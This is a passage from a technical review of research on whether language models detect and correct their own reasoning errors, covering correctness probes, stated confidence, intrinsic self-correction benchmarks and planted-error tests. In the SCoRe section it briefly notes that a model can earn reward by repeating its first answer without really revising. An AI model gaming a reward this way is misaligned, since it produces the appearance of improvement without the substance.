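The result is much less certain for the other models. Five of the nine, which ranged from 1.5 to 72 billion weights, had AUROCs above 0.9 in cross-validation on the 100 training problems. Yuan and colleagues tested only two of these five on separate problems, and the 1.5B model's AUROC fell from 0.918 to 0.724. The highest AUROC, 0.977 for the 72B model, comes from the same problems they used to choose which layer to probe. That model also solved only 33% of the problems, compared with 53% for the 3B model from the same family. This may be because a length limit cut off some of its solutions. A probe would easily detect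 such unfinished endings.

A probe might also detect that a problem is difficult, which would predict errors without identifying one. Di Cicco (2026), in *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, predicted with an AUROC of 0.881 whether a 4B model's programs would work before the model had written any tokens. There was no mistake to detect yet, so the probe must have picked up something about the task or the model's readiness for it. This could also explain why Yuan and colleagues found that activations after the first step of a solution predicted the outcome with an AUROC of 0.79.

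To control for difficulty, Yuan and colleagues had models attempt each of 50 problems five times. Only problems with both right and wrong attempts were informative, which left 13 to 24 per model. The probe's average error score was 0.48 for the 3B model's wrong attempts and 0.28 for its right ones. The 7B model and Llama-3.1-8B showed similar gaps, but in the 14B model the scores were nearly equal, at 0.50 and 0.45. In a 7B model distilled from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, right attempts scored higher than wrong ones, based on just 14 problems. Some probes therefore seem to detect something about the particular attempt, but the experiment doesn't measure how much of the 0.953 depends on it.

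Yuan and colleagues also call the signal invisible in the text, because a classifier based on word frequencies in the first step scored only 0.59. Stronger text classifiers narrow this gap. Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, report 0.81 for a probe on an 8B reasoning model and 0.77 for a classifier that used only eleven text features, such as how often the model checked its work. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) found that a language model trained to read the text could match a probe across different questions, although the activations still helped distinguish two answers to the same question.

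Finding where a solution went wrong is harder still. Subhnil and colleagues had the model continue each wrong solution several times from various points to find the step after which it almost never recovered. In the 8B model, the probe rated 81% of the solutions with such a step as more likely right than wrong. In the 4B model, a probe trained to find the step did not beat a rule based on the solution's length in any of ten runs. Averaging several probes sometimes helped, and the labels were noisy, so the activations may contain more information than these probes extracted.

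### Can the signal fix what it detects?

Yuan and colleagues call the signal "diagnostic, not causal" because they could not use it to improve the models' reasoning. Subtracting the probe's error direction from the activations while a model wrote its solution raised accuracy by at most 4 percentage points, and at the highest strength it lowered the 3B model's accuracy by 6. When they used the probe to choose among 12 attempts, the 3B model's accuracy was 62%, compared with 56% for a random choice and 75% for the most common answer.

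Their main evidence is an activation patching experiment on problems that a model sometimes solved and sometimes failed. These are some of its results:

| Change to the activations | Qwen2.5-3B accuracy | Qwen2.5-7B accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65% | 33% |
| Replaced with those of a correct attempt | 35% | 33% |
| Equal blend with those of a correct attempt | 0% | 7% |
| Error direction subtracted at half strength | 65% | 47% |

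The last row does not fit their conclusion, since subtracting the error direction raised the 7B model's accuracy from 33% to 47%. The paper doesn't give the number of cases, but all the 7B results are multiples of one fifteenth. If there were 15 cases, the model went from five right answers to seven. An experiment that small can't show whether the signal is causal.

The failures are also hard to interpret. Activations from another attempt carry information about that attempt's words and numbers, so inserting them can disrupt a solution for reasons unrelated to correctness. The equal blend did more damage than full replacement, which suggests the mixture itself was harmful. Even without these problems, a negative result would show only that inserting the activations doesn't improve answers. A signal can affect a model's behaviour without supplying a solution, as Gemma's post-answer confidence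 signal did.

*On Reasoning Correctness Directions* (Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence that a signal can be readable without being useful for steering. They trained a model with three million weights on a game of combining six numbers to reach a target. Given 3, 6, 10, 10, 50 and 75 and a target of 425, the model can start with 10 × 50 = 500 and then subtract 75. If it starts with 6 × 75 = 450, it reaches a dead end and has to go back.

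By the end of an attempt, probes predicted whether the final answer would be correct with an AUROC of about 0.94. Steering attention heads along various directions, including one optimised to make correct answers more likely, helped with at most 5 of 256 problems, and the settings that achieved this made 3 or 4 others worse. Steering changed how long the attempts were and how often the model backtracked, but it didn't make the model reason better.

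More specific interventions have worked. Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, asked Llama-3.1-8B to evaluate 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7). After adding 5 and 9 to get 14, the model multiplied by 7 too early. Using an attribution graph for this step, they found a highly active feature associated with multiplication. When they set it to zero, the model added 7 first and reached the correct answer, 147. The correction, which they describe as a proof of concept, depended on researchers finding the feature.

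*Manifold-Guided Attention Steering* (2026) automates the choice of when to intervene by steering attention heads only when their outputs drift towards a pattern typical of errors. It reports results up to 10.8% better than constant steering in three model families. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) builds a separate direction for each question. It sorts activations from the model's own reasoning by whether copying them into another run gives the right answer. The resulting directions led to correct answers more often than the original reasoning did. However, the sorting requires knowing the right answer, so the model could not use this method by itself.

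These results show that error signals can help repair reasoning in some cases. They suggest that information about the specific computation that failed is more useful than a direction meaning roughly "this is going wrong."

### Confident at the first mistake

Yuan and colleagues' models rated their solutions only after finishing them. In *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor*, Theron (2026) asked for ratings during the solution, when the model could still change its approach. After each step, the model wrote how confident it was in that step and in everything so far being correct.

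Four models with 7 to 14.7 billion weights made 15,200 attempts at mathematics problems. Theron kept the attempts at problems that a model solved sometimes but not always. Among these, Claude Opus 5.5 found 2,017 flawed solutions and identified the first mistaken step in each. Theron checked 30 cases by hand and agreed with the location of the mistake in 28.

At the first mistake, average confidence in the solution so far was 95.1% for Qwen2.5-7B, 97.2% for Llama-3.1-8B, 99.2% for Mistral-7B and 99.9% for Phi-4. These figures are close to the 95.5–100% that the models gave in solutions without mistakes. Confidence dropped by 10 points or more at 8.7% of Llama's first mistakes and at no more than 1.6% of the other models' first mistakes. Theron also compared steps at the same position in a solution, because later steps are more likely to be wrong, and found an AUROC between 0.50 and 0.56.

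The models also failed to account for risk accumulating across steps. If each of three steps has a 95% chance of being right given the steps before it, the chance that all three are right is 0.95³, or about 86%. At the first mistake, Qwen's confidence in the whole solution was on average 9 points higher than its ratings of the steps implied. Qwen was largely repeating its rating of the latest step.

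### The effect of inserted doubt

Theron then cut off flawed solutions just after the first mistake, replaced both confidence ratings with either 95% or 10%, and let the models continue. A rating of 10% doesn't reveal what is wrong, but it made all four models more likely to reach the right answer. When Theron did the same with solutions that contained no mistake so far, a rating of 10% made the right answer less likely.

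| Model | Flawed solutions corrected, 95% rating | Flawed solutions corrected, 10% rating | Sound solutions still right, 95% rating | Sound solutions still right, 10% rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 21.2% | 27.5% | 92.6% | 89.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10.6% | 20.8% | 81.8% | 68.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 4.7% | 8.4% | 69.7% | 62.1% |
| Phi-4 | 2.0% | 24.5% | 93.8% | 75.7% |

The gains on flawed solutions range from 3.7 to 22.5 points when comparing the 10% rating with an inserted 95% rating. When comparing it with the models' own ratings instead, the gains are slightly smaller for three of the models, and Llama's falls from 10.2 to 7.4 points. The largest gain, Phi-4's, comes from only 25 flawed solutions, each continued eight times.

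Telling the models to re-examine their work whenever the rating fell below 50% strengthened both effects in Llama. With this instruction and a 10% rating, Llama corrected 32.5% of flawed solutions, but the rating reduced its success on sound ones from 76.2% to 53.4%.

Whether inserting doubt helps overall depends on how often it follows a real mistake. If a share *p* of the insertions do, the average change in accuracy is

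*p* × (gain on flawed solutions) − (1 − *p*) × (loss on sound solutions)

This is positive when *p* is greater than loss / (gain + loss). For Llama without the extra instruction, the gain is 10.2 points and the loss is 13.0, so more than 56% of the insertions must follow a mistake. The threshold is 36% for Qwen, 45% for Phi-4 and 67% for Mistral. The models' own ratings aren't accurate enough to meet these thresholds, because they barely differ between mistaken and correct steps.

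A probe of the activations might catch errors that the network misses. Sun and colleagues' detector flagged 200 steps in Gemma 2 2B's solutions to word problems, and 178 of them (89%) were wrong. But roughly half the steps in their test were wrong, so that percentage would be lower in ordinary use, where mistakes are rarer. The detector also covered only addition, and prompting the model to redo the flagged steps corrected at most 11.8% of the errors.

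### Where the information gets lost

Networks can fail to use this information at several points. In Bertolazzi and colleagues' models, the correct sum mostly appeared after the comparison that depended on it. In Gemma 2 2B, information about the right digit reached the last layers, but the model did not fully use it in its output. Theron's models could act on doubts stated in the text, but they almost never stated doubts themselves.

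Yuan and colleagues and Theron both included Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B in their studies, but Yuan and colleagues' main probe read the activations at the end of a solution, while Theron asked the models for their confidence at the first mistake. Their combined results therefore don't show that the models detect their mistakes as they make them but fail to report them. When Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues trained ordinary probes on single steps by Llama-3.1-8B, the AUROC was only 0.53–0.56, no better than Theron's figure for the same model's stated confidence.

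The model's activations may therefore contain little information about an error when it occurs. In Qwen2.5-7B, the gap between the probe's scores for wrong and right solutions grew from 0.11 to 0.38 as the solutions progressed, which suggests that evidence of an error can build up afterwards. But a classifier that Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues based on attribution graphs reached 0.92 on single arithmetic steps and 0.70 on word problems, so some information was present in a form that simple probes missed.

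Theron leaves three explanations open. A model may tend to continue as if a step it has already written were right. It may be unable to recognise the mistake at all. Or it may register uncertainty internally but be unable to express it as a percentage. Showing the model its own unfinished solution in a fresh prompt would help to separate the first explanation from the second, and reading its activations would test the third, but Theron did neither.

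Most of this evidence comes from small models. The evidence for the timing explanation comes from models with at most 3.8 billion weights. Yuan and colleagues intervened on two models, with 3 and 7 billion weights, and Theron tested models with up to 14.7 billion. None of Theron's models was trained with the reinforcement learning that teaches reasoning models to backtrack. Reasoning models often write "wait" and reconsider a step without prompting, so they may produce some of the doubt that Theron had to insert.

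## Can a network correct its own answers without outside help?

To correct an answer deliberately, a model must detect that the answer is wrong, locate the mistake and repair it, and it can fail at any of these steps. A model that solves the problem again may also reach the right answer by chance, without detecting that its first one was wrong.

In intrinsic self-correction, a model revises its answer without help from tools, correct labels, people or other models. Running a program and reading the error message doesn't count, because the message gives the model new information. Revising after a person says "that's wrong" doesn't count either, because the person has already detected the error.

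### Repairs and breakages

A model that reviews all its answers will turn some wrong ones right and some right ones wrong. With each change counted as a share of all the questions,

new accuracy = old accuracy + wrong-to-right − right-to-wrong

In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) measured both changes for five models. One test used SAT problems, which extend the 2-SAT problems described earlier to longer clauses. When Mistral Large reviewed its SAT answers, it corrected 32.5% of all its answers and spoiled 2.1%, so its accuracy rose from 34.6% to 65.0%. On multiple-choice questions from BBEH, a set of hard reasoning tasks, Claude Haiku 4.5 corrected 12.75% and spoiled 13.25%, so its accuracy fell from 35.0% to 34.5%.

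Haiku's review was far from idle, since it changed the correctness of 26% of the answers. The changes just cancelled out. To see when they will, let *a* be the old accuracy, *f* the share of wrong answers that the review fixes and *b* the share of right answers that it breaks. The review raises accuracy if (1 − *a*)*f* is greater than *ab*, which means

*a* < *f* / (*f* + *b*)

Haiku fixed about 20% of its wrong answers and broke about 38% of its right ones. At those rates, reviewing its answers helps a model only if its accuracy is below 34%, and Haiku's was 35%. On SAT, Mistral fixed 50% and broke 6%, rates that would help any model with accuracy below 89%.

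Self-correction raises accuracy only if it fixes more answers than it breaks, and this condition gets harder to meet as models improve. A model that is right 95% of the time has 19 right answers for every wrong one, so it must fix wrong answers at more than 19 times the rate at which it breaks right ones.

### The negative result of 2023

By 2023, several teams had reported that language models could improve their answers by criticising and rewriting them. A method by Kim and colleagues seemed to add about 7 percentage points on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and about 15 on CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* that this method used the correct answers to decide when to stop. The review ended if the model's answer was right, so the model could not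 replace a right answer with a wrong one, and the right-to-wrong term in the accounting above was zero.

Huang and colleagues repeated the tests with and without this help. The table shows accuracy after up to two rounds of review.

| Model and test | First answer | Reviewed with correct labels | Reviewed without them |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 84.3% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 89.7% | 41.8% |
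| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 97.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 85.5% | 80.0% |

Random guessing could account for most of GPT-3.5's gain on CommonSenseQA, the most impressive in the table. With labels, its accuracy rose from 75.8% to 89.7%. Each question has five options, so if the first answer is wrong, two different guesses among the other four will include the right one half the time. This would raise accuracy to 87.9%.

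Without labels, every model that Huang and colleagues tested did worse after reviewing its answers. On GSM8K, GPT-3.5 kept its first answer about three-quarters of the time, but when it changed an answer, it was more likely to make a correct answer wrong than to correct a wrong one. It changed its answers more often on CommonSenseQA, where the wrong options tend to look relevant and asking the model to find problems with its answer may lead it to choose one of those options.

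Accuracy on GSM8K still fell when the instructions were more neutral, such as telling the model that its answer could be either correct or incorrect. After two rounds of review, Llama 2 dropped from 62.0% to between 30.5% and 41.5%, while GPT-4-Turbo dropped from 91.5% to 90% or 91%, a difference of one to three questions out of 200. The evidence of serious harm therefore comes mainly from the weaker models, and the safer conclusion about GPT-4-Turbo is that reviewing didn't help.

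Huang and colleagues offered an intuitive explanation. If the first prompt is good, the first answer is already the best the model can do with it. Asking for a review adds no information about the question but changes the input, which can lead the model to a worse answer.

### Weak first attempts

Revision can also look useful because incomplete instructions weakened the first attempt. Huang and colleagues found this in a task of writing text that contains a given set of words. With the original prompts, revision raised the score from 53.0% to 61.1%, but the instructions for revising were more informative than the instructions for writing. When they gave the model the full requirements at the start, its first attempt scored 81.8%, and revision lowered this to 75.1%.

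Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, found that studies across the field had started from needlessly weak first answers. One study asked models to remove harmful content from their answers but had not told them to avoid it when first answering. Another gave its models worked examples with wrong labels for the first attempt and correct labels for the revision. Kamoi and colleagues proposed that a fair test must start from the best answer the model can give with the resources available during review.

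This rule also applies to tools. If a model may search the web only when it revises, its improvement mostly shows that searching helps, because it could have been allowed to search before answering. But letting a model run code only during revision is fair, because it has nothing to run until it has written something, although the correction is then no longer intrinsic.

Kamoi and colleagues surveyed work up to May 2024 and found no convincing case in which a model, using only prompts, corrected its own answers to general tasks. They agreed with most earlier studies that models can revise well if they receive reliable feedback, so the difficulty is producing that feedback.

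They allowed an exception for tasks in which checking is much easier than answering. In the Game of 24, players combine four numbers to make 24. Finding a combination that works can take many attempts, but checking one only requires doing the arithmetic. Similarly, a model that has listed politicians born in New York can check each name separately, which is easier than judging the whole list.

They did not treat the negative results as final either, because most of those experiments used simple prompts to ask for feedback, and better prompts might produce better feedback.

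### CorrectBench

A year later, a larger comparison found more favourable results. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (Tie, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) introduced CorrectBench, which applies different correction methods to the same models and questions. In one method, Self-Refine, the model criticises its answer and rewrites it. Averaged over the models tested, Self-Refine raised accuracy from 75.1% to 81.8% on MATH, a set of competition problems, and from 18.6% to 40.7% on GPQA, which contains graduate-level science questions.

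GPQA questions come with four options, so guessing should score 25%. If the models saw the options, the initial score of 18.6% suggests that something was wrong with the first prompt or with how the researchers read the answers. A second pass could then improve the score a lot just by fixing that problem. This would be another case of the weak first attempts that Kamoi and colleagues described.

CorrectBench also tested the simpler method of asking for a chain of thought and accepting the first answer. On GSM8K, this scored 92.0%, compared with 91.7% for Self-Refine and 86.5% for the ordinary prompt, so writing out the reasoning once helped about as much as revising. But on GPQA the chain of thought scored only 16.5%, so it can't explain the gains there.

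The results depended heavily on the method. Tie and colleagues tested Reflexion, which is designed to use outside feedback, without its tools, and it lowered accuracy on GSM8K from 86.5% to 67.6%.

Tie and colleagues also had Claude 3.5 Sonnet review right and wrong answers from various models. With a method called Chain-of-Verification, in which the model writes itself questions to check the answer, Claude fixed 40.8% of the wrong answers and broke only 7.5% of the right ones. Whether such rates improve overall accuracy depends on how many answers were right at the start. On HotpotQA, a test that requires combining several facts, Claude fixed 52.1% and broke 6.7%. Its own first answers on that test were 88.3% correct. If it had reviewed them at the same rates, it would have gained 6.1 percentage points and lost 5.9, for a net gain of about 0.2.

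### Tasks that are easy to check

In 2026, Stav and colleagues used SAT to test the exception that Kamoi and colleagues had allowed. SAT is an extreme case of a task in which checking is easier than answering. A problem with 20 variables has over a million possible assignments, but checking one only requires seeing whether it makes each clause true.

All five models improved significantly on SAT. Besides Mistral's jump, Claude Haiku 4.5 rose from 75.6% to 93.6%, DeepSeek V3.1 from 78.6% to 92.7%, and Gemini 3 Pro Preview from 97% to 100%. Most importantly, the models rarely changed a right answer to a wrong one. They did so on at most 2.1% of the SAT problems, compared with up to 13.25% on the other question-answering tests.

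SAT might be a special case for other reasons, so Stav and colleagues also looked at the many tasks in BBEH. They had GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 rate how easy each task was to check and how much reasoning it required. The average gain from revision rose with both ratings, with a rank correlation of 0.65 for ease of checking and 0.54 for reasoning (0 means no relationship and 1 means identical rankings). On tasks that scored low on both, such as recommending a film, revision tended to have no effect or make answers worse. Stav and colleagues treat this analysis, which relies on ratings from language models, as indicative only, but it agrees with the SAT results.

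A revision can also go wrong because a task has no definite answer to check. In the word game Codenames, a player gives a one-word clue that should lead a partner to certain words and away from others. When Claude Haiku 4.5 reviewed its clues, it replaced about 99% of them, and its average score fell from 0.99 to 0.89. The other four models improved, but only two improved significantly.

These results qualify the claim in the title of Huang and colleagues' paper more than they contradict its evidence. Huang and colleagues mainly tested school mathematics and general knowledge, where a model has to check its answer with much the same ability that produced it.

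### Checking, or just more computation?

Mistral's accuracy on SAT nearly doubled on the second pass, whereas a fresh attempt of the same quality would have left average accuracy unchanged. The model may have improved by checking its first answer, but it also had more room to work and an earlier attempt to build on. Gemma's gain on its second attempts at trivia questions may not have come from checking either, because only the first prompt had forbidden reasoning.

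A fairer test compares self-correction with a method that uses the same amount of computation but does no checking. This is usually self-consistency, which samples several answers to the same question from a model and takes the most common one. Huang and colleagues compared it with multi-agent debate, in which several copies of a model criticise one another's answers. On GSM8K, a single answer from GPT-3.5 was right 76.7% of the time. One round of debate, which used six responses, scored 83.2%, while a vote among six responses scored 85.3%. With nine responses, debate scored 83.0% and voting 88.2%.

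Stav and colleagues made no such comparison, so it is unknown how much of the SAT gain came from checking. Mistral kept 94% of its correct SAT answers and fixed half of the wrong ones, as one would expect from a model that tests each answer and replaces those that fail. This isn't proof, because a model could also get an easy problem right twice without any checking.

On another test, the same model behaved quite differently, and its review looked much more like answering the questions again than checking its answers. Haiku first got 11% of a sample of multiple-choice questions right on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge. On review, it changed more than three-quarters of those right answers but corrected about as many wrong ones, and finished at 13.5%.

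### Finding the mistake

A model that knows only that its answer is wrong must start again, whereas knowing where the mistake is would let it keep the correct part. Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors*, studied finding mistakes separately from fixing them. They collected 2,186 step-by-step solutions by Google's PaLM 2 and marked the first mistake in each, if there was one. In one solution, the model had to put four words in alphabetical order. It sorted "phone" and "ponderosa" correctly but left out "hypochlorite" when it put the list back together.

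People without special training agreed almost perfectly on where such mistakes were. But GPT-4, the best of the five language models tested at the time, correctly located the mistake or reported that there was none for only 52.9% of the solutions. *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025) reports that models often failed to find the first wrong step in students' solutions, even when given a correct solution for comparison.

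Tyen and colleagues then gave PaLM 2 the true location of the mistake in its solution. They cut the solution off just before that step, had the model rewrite the step until it produced something different, and let it continue to a new answer. For comparison, they repeated the procedure with locations chosen at random.

| Task | Wrong answers fixed, true location | Wrong answers fixed, random location | Right answers broken, true location | Right answers broken, random location |
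|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting words | 23.5% | 11.8% | 11.1% | 15.6% |
| Tracking swapped objects | 43.9% | 20.4% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| Logical deduction | 36.9% | 21.6% | 11.4% | 13.3% |
| Multistep arithmetic | 18.0% | 10.6% | 0% | 8.9% |
| Matching brackets | 18.1% | 5.2% | 6.8% | 15.9% |

Using the true location of the mistake fixed 1.7 to 3.5 times as many wrong answers as using a random location, but most wrong answers stayed wrong, partly because a rewritten step can contain a new mistake. Some right answers also became wrong, because a solution with a mistake can still reach the right answer by luck, and rewriting the mistaken step can change that answer.

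On the task of tracking swapped objects, Tyen and colleagues calculated that the rates at which correction fixed wrong answers and spoiled right ones would raise a model's accuracy from 50% to 68.6%, but would lower it from 99% to 92.8%. They also simulated giving the model less reliable information about where its mistakes were, and found that for most tasks the gains began to outweigh the losses when about 60–70% of the locations were right. They trained a small model to find mistakes, and it did better than prompting PaLM 2 on four of the five tasks, but its accuracy never exceeded 38%.

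### When hints hurt

*Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (Li, 2026) reports that models were worse at fixing their mistakes when they were told where the mistakes were. Li gave three models 500 of the more complex GSM8K problems and kept only the wrong answers. Li then asked each model whether its answer was right and had it try to correct the answer, with and without a hint about where the mistake was.

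| Model | Wrong answers | Recognised as wrong | Fixed without a hint | Fixed with a hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Chat | 30 | 56.7% | 16.7% | 26.7% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 168 | 81.5% | 26.8% | 15.5% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 148 | 10.1% | 29.1% | 12.8% |

Li's results don't conflict with those of Tyen and colleagues, because Li's hints were the models' own guesses about where they had gone wrong, and models are bad at guessing this. A wrong hint directs attention to a sound step and implies that the others are fine. Tyen and colleagues also removed the mistake and everything after it, while Li's models could still see the whole faulty solution. Li's paper states that hints hurt all the models, but DeepSeek-Chat did better with them, fixing eight answers instead of five.

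Li's main claim, the "accuracy-correction paradox", is that the strongest model is the worst at correcting itself. Li suggests that strong models make fewer but deeper mistakes. About 62% of GPT-3.5's mistakes were calculation errors, while most of DeepSeek's came from misreading the problem or reasoning badly about it. This explanation is plausible, but the models classified their own mistakes, and their ability to judge their own work is what is in doubt.

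The sample is also too small to establish a paradox. DeepSeek made only 30 errors and fixed five. If it had fixed three more, it would have matched GPT-3.5. The 95% confidence interval for its correction rate runs from 6% to 35%, which includes the rates of both other models.

Claude 3 Haiku recognised only 15 of its 148 wrong answers but fixed 43 when asked to check its work. Most of those corrections can't have depended on the kind of recognition that Li measured, so the model probably solved the problems again. Because Li retried only wrong answers, the study doesn't show how many right answers the same request would have made wrong. Li also measured recognition only on wrong answers, so a model that called every answer wrong would have scored 100%.

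### One thought at a time

Models may find mistakes more easily if their reasoning comes in clear steps. Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs*, built a system around this idea, called Thought-ICS. It prompts the model for one complete thought at a time and numbers them. The system then runs a loop:

- The model, or an outside checker that knows the right answer, decides whether the final answer is correct.
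- If it isn't, the model names the first faulty thought.
- The system deletes that thought and everything after it.
- The model continues from the remaining thoughts to a new answer.

Samanta and colleagues tested eight models with 3 to 120 billion weights on six sets of questions. With the outside checker, the system gained 20–40% over ordinary chain of thought. Some of this gain may come from dividing the reasoning into separate thoughts, which sometimes improved even the first answer.

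The model was two to four times as likely to reach the right answer when the thoughts left after the cut contained no mistake as when a mistake remained. With separate thoughts, about 60–80% of the cuts left no mistake behind, compared with 30–45% in ordinary chains of thought. These figures rely on labels from three stronger models, which all identified the same faulty thought in only 51% of cases, so the labels are better suited to comparing the two formats than to measuring how often the tested models were right.

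The gains depended on the outside checker. When the models judged their own answers, they flagged 68.3% of the wrong ones but also 33.1% of the right ones. As a result, they made 10.9% of the right answers wrong and corrected only 6.2% of the wrong ones. Samanta and colleagues then had each model judge each answer nine times. Even when all nine judgements had to agree that an answer was wrong, the models made 6.0% of the right answers wrong and corrected 3.5% of the wrong ones.

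Thought-ICS did better with a rule that restored the first answer when a model labeled its answer wrong but could not find a faulty thought, or when it kept revising until it ran out of attempts. In both situations, the final answer was usually worse than the first. With this rule, Thought-ICS made a net gain without the outside checker and beat Self-Refine and Chain-of-Verification on seven of the eight models. The rule makes use of the fact that failing to find a mistake is some evidence that there isn't one.

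Samanta and colleagues are unsure whether to call this self-correction or just an organised way of trying again. The better results after a clean cut show that the location matters. But once the system has made the cut, the model needs only the ability it used to write the first answer.

### Training a model to revise

The models discussed so far were only instructed to revise, but models can also be trained to do it. *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (2024) introduced a method called SCoRe, which has a model attempt each problem twice and adjusts its weights to make successful attempts more likely. This kind of training can easily fail, because the model can get a high reward by giving its best answer first and then repeating it, without learning to revise.

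SCoRe's two stages are meant to prevent this. The first stage rewards only the second attempt and keeps the first close to what the original model would have written, so the model has to learn to improve on typical mistakes. The second stage trains both attempts and adds a bonus for progress between them. If *r₁* and *r₂* are 1 for a right attempt and 0 for a wrong one, the second attempt earns

*r₂* + α(*r₂* − *r₁*)

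where α sets the size of the bonus. With α = 2, for example, fixing a wrong answer earns 3 and keeping a right one earns 1. Leaving a wrong answer wrong earns nothing, and spoiling a right one costs 2.

On MATH, the trained model's second attempts were 4.4 points more accurate than its first. It fixed 14.5% of its wrong answers, up from 9.5% before the training. The training had a larger effect on how often it changed right answers to wrong ones, which fell from 15.8% to 1.4%. *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* also trained a model on one set of programming problems and tested it on another, where its second attempts gained 12.2 points over its first.

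To learn to correct itself, a model has to train on its own mistakes. Another method trained a model on a fixed collection of wrong answers paired with right ones. That model became nearly as good as SCoRe's at repairing faulty programs it was given, but worse at correcting its own answers than it had been before this training. Repairing a given program doesn't require deciding whether it needs repair, and a fixed collection may not contain the mistakes the model currently makes.

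Reasoning models learn a similar skill within a single answer. Their developers use reinforcement learning that rewards a chain of thought mainly for reaching the right final answer, so no one has to mark which steps are wrong. If the model writes a wrong step, then "wait", then redoes the step correctly and reaches the right answer, training makes the whole chain more likely, including the "wait" and the correction. A chain that carries on from the mistake usually ends in a wrong answer and gets no reward.

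This could explain why a separate review does little for some of these models. Tie and colleagues found only small changes in DeepSeek-V3, whose developers had passed on checking and reflection patterns from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. But DeepSeek-V3 was also among the most accurate models on nearly every test, so it had fewer mistakes to fix and more correct answers that a review could make wrong.

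Both kinds of training need correct answers, as did the betting networks of Cleeremans and colleagues. After training, the ability to revise is in the weights, and the model can use it on new problems without being given the correct answers.

### Recovering from planted errors

Researchers can test self-correction by planting an error in a model's solution and watching what the model does next. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (September 2026), Jia and Mu started from problems that a model had solved correctly. They altered one step of its solution, deleted everything after it and had the model continue. In some cases they replaced a number or an operation, and in others they changed the step to confidently assert a wrong option or rule out the right one. The table shows how often the model then reached a wrong answer.

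| Model | GSM8K | MMLU (general knowledge) | BBH (hard reasoning) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 3.9% | 22.3% | 40.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12.4% | 62.8% | 65.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 7B | 5.1% | 2.7% | 16.8% |

Gemma nearly always recovered from planted errors on school mathematics but failed much more often on harder material. Because the errors were of different kinds, Jia and Mu also compared altered numbers alone, which misled Gemma in 3.9% of cases on GSM8K and 64.5% on the multistep arithmetic problems in BBH. Models therefore recover least on the problems where they are most likely to make their own mistakes. The BBH figures are probably too high because some right answers given as words or letters were counted as wrong. Two people checked a random sample and found that the model followed the error in 24% of BBH cases, not 44%, which was still more than on the other two tests.

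DeepSeek-R1-Distill learned to reason by imitating text from DeepSeek-R1. It followed planted errors far less often than the other two models on MMLU and BBH, as one would expect if it had picked up the habit of going back over earlier steps. On GSM8K it followed them slightly more often than Gemma did, although Jia and Mu describe its rates as uniformly lower.

The model may also have succeeded by copying the right answer from its earlier reasoning. It reasons at length before it writes its solution, and Jia and Mu planted the errors in the solution. If the earlier reasoning stayed in the input, it probably contained the right answer, and the model had little to correct. The test also used only solutions with at least four steps, which changed the mix of questions.

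A model that reaches the right answer hasn't necessarily detected the error. It may write "wait, the problem says 3, not 7", or it may silently carry on as if the altered step weren't there. Jia and Mu used another language model to classify the recoveries, but the results depended heavily on its instructions. It labelled 4.0% of the recoveries silent with one set of instructions and 89.2% with another. Two people who labelled a sample agreed on nearly every case, and they found fewer explicit corrections than the language model had with its main instructions.

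A planted error may also be easier for a model to reject than one of its own, because the model would have been unlikely to write it. Similarly, Gemma 3 27B rejected other models' wrong answers more readily than its own. The small models that Theron tested rarely lowered their confidence at their own first mistakes. Jia and Mu started only with problems that the model could solve, so their results provide little evidence about mistakes that come from not knowing how to solve a problem.

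### Work without a single right answer

Nearly all of these tests have a single right answer, but much work doesn't. The research group Epoch AI tests models on tasks its own staff do, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and judges the results as it would judge a person's work. Hong, Burnham and Bye reported in *We tried to automate Epoch* (October 2026) that the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average.

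*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models in November, including the successors of the two in its title. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, not even the two that lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities.

These results describe finished work and don't separate the errors the models fixed from the ones they introduced, so they don't show how well the models can revise. The models fell short even though they could use tools and gather information, which intrinsic self-correction doesn't allow. Research plans and designs are much harder to check than SAT assignments, so Stav and colleagues' results suggest that a second pass would improve them less.

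## Can a network report how it reached its answer?

A language model's explanation of an answer can be plausible without being accurate. Even an accurate explanation may not depend on the process it describes. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) gives the example of a model that calls itself a transformer. The statement is true, but the model learned to write it in training and did not inspect its own architecture.

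Lindsey sets four conditions for an introspective report. It must be accurate, and it must be grounded, which means that a different internal state would have led to a different report. The state must also influence the report internally, so a model that draws conclusions from its own earlier text does not qualify. Finally, the model must represent something about the state before reporting it. Suppose researchers push a model's activations towards the word "love" and ask what it is thinking about. It may begin "I am thinking about" and then complete the sentence with "love". The report is accurate and grounded, but the model may not have represented anything about that state before producing the word.

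### Adding 36 and 59

In 2025, Anthropic used attribution graphs to trace how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. The graph contained two pathways that ran side by side:

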